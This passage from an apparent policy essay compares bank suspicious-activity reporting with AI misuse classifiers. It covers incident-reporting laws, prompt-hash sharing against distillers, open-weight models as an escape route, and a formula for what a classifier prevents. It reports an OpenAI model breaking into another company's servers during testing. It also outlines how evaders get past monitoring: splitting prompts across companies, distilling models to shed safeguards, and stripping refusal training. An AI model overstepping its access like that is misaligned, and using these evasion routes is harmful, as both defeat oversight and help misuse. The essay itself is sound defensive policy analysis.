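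Legal protection wouldn't make every kind of evasion visible. Under one proposal, companies would share details of suspicious accounts, their network origins and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. With an ordinary hash, changing one word changes the whole code. Hashes could therefore expose a distiller who sends identical prompts to several companies, but not someone who asks one company about batteries and another about motors. Account details could connect those two requests if the user paid for both accounts with the same card.

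### Reports of incidents

Some AI companies have legal duties to report to the authorities. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would add a federal reporting duty in the United States, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill followed an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into another company's servers during testing. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill's main purpose as ensuring that developers can slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems.

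An AI company files an incident report after something has gone wrong, whereas a bank files a SAR when a customer merely looks suspicious. A series of harmless-looking questions from one account would rarely count as an incident, so a company could meet its reporting duties without telling the government about most attempts to evade its classifiers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that mandatory reporting should be narrow, because broad definitions would produce so many reports that the important ones would be hard to find. It would leave near misses and false alarms to voluntary channels. The forum's members have an interest in a narrow duty because they would have to file these reports, but Takáts's model of defensive reporting supports the argument.

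The forum also warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a duty to report, and it points out that a government office needs staff who can act on the reports it receives. A SAR system for AI would need many such staff. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, companies required to report every flag would send the government about 5,000 reports on innocent users and 95 on guilty ones, each revealing part of a private conversation. Limiting the duty to cases that a human reviewer considers both serious and credible would avoid most of the reports on innocent users.

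### Where evaders can go instead

Launderers can avoid banks at first by sending couriers abroad with cash, hiding payments in false prices for traded goods, or using cryptocurrency. Some of these routes are also monitored. Travellers must report more than $10,000 in cash when they enter or leave the United States, and splitting the cash to avoid that report is also structuring. The same offence covers splitting cash payments to businesses that must report large ones. Many cryptocurrency exchanges must identify their customers.

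Most launderers also want to spend the money eventually. They can pay for restaurant meals in cash for years, but to buy a house or company shares, or to show a respectable income, they usually have to bring the money back into the banking system. A bank then has another chance to ask where it came from.

An AI user may never have to return to a monitored service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own or rented computers. Just Security notes that a developer's external classifiers don't constrain such a model, and that users can cheaply remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Its answers are as useful as those from a monitored service of equal ability, and using them doesn't require going through that service.

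The main limit is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but that gap has been shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 6–10 months behind on cyber abilities in 2025 and 4–7 months behind by mid-2026. Meserole made a slightly different comparison, telling Congress that the American lead over foreign models had fallen from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

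*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) raises the concern that a distilled model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the new model's developer then releases it openly, anyone can misuse it without a classifier blocking them. A company that blocks distillers therefore helps prevent misuse as well as protecting its own business.

### Which misuse a classifier can prevent

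The value of a classifier depends on what an evader could do without the monitored model. Suppose the monitored model gives someone a probability *m* of completing a harmful task, an open-weight model gives a probability *o*, and the classifier stops a share *c* of attempts. If the person uses whichever model offers the better chance, the classifier lowers the probability of success by

*m* − max(*o*, (1 − *c*)*m*)

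Here are three invented cases with a classifier that stops 90% of attempts:

| Task | Monitored model, no classifier | Monitored model, classifier | Open-weight model | Reduction due to classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 95% | 9.5% | 90% | 5 points |
| Hard task that only the newest models do well | 60% | 6% | 5% | 54 points |
| The same hard task six months later | 70% | 7% | 60% | 10 points |

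The classifier works equally well in all three rows but prevents much more in the second. A perfect classifier would add only one percentage point there and nothing in the other two, because the evader would use the open-weight model instead. In a real case of this, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-5 added nothing to a downloadable model's score on their biology questions.

This is a reason to aim the strictest classifiers at abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. Blocking questions that a free model answers equally well prevents little misuse and still produces false alarms. It may also push honest security researchers to unmonitored models, much as the judge in the border case expected honest customers to cross Yarbrough Drive.

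The formula assumes that evaders know their options and switch whenever switching helps, but many don't. The man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas simply asked ChatGPT. Running a large open-weight model takes money and some technical skill, so a refusal may be enough to stop an impulsive or incompetent person. Skilled attackers don't always switch either. The espionage group that Anthropic caught could have used open-weight models but used Claude, presumably because it was better or more convenient.

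A classifier mostly just delays a determined and capable evader, though. By the AI Security Institute's estimate, the delay would be four to seven months for a new cyber ability, provided the evader can't get past the classifier sooner. Defenders can use those months to prepare. Anthropic, for example, first gave its Mythos model to a limited group of partners, who used it to strengthen their defences before similar abilities spread. The same delay probably helps less against biological weapons, because a new vaccine usually takes longer to develop and distribute than a software fix.
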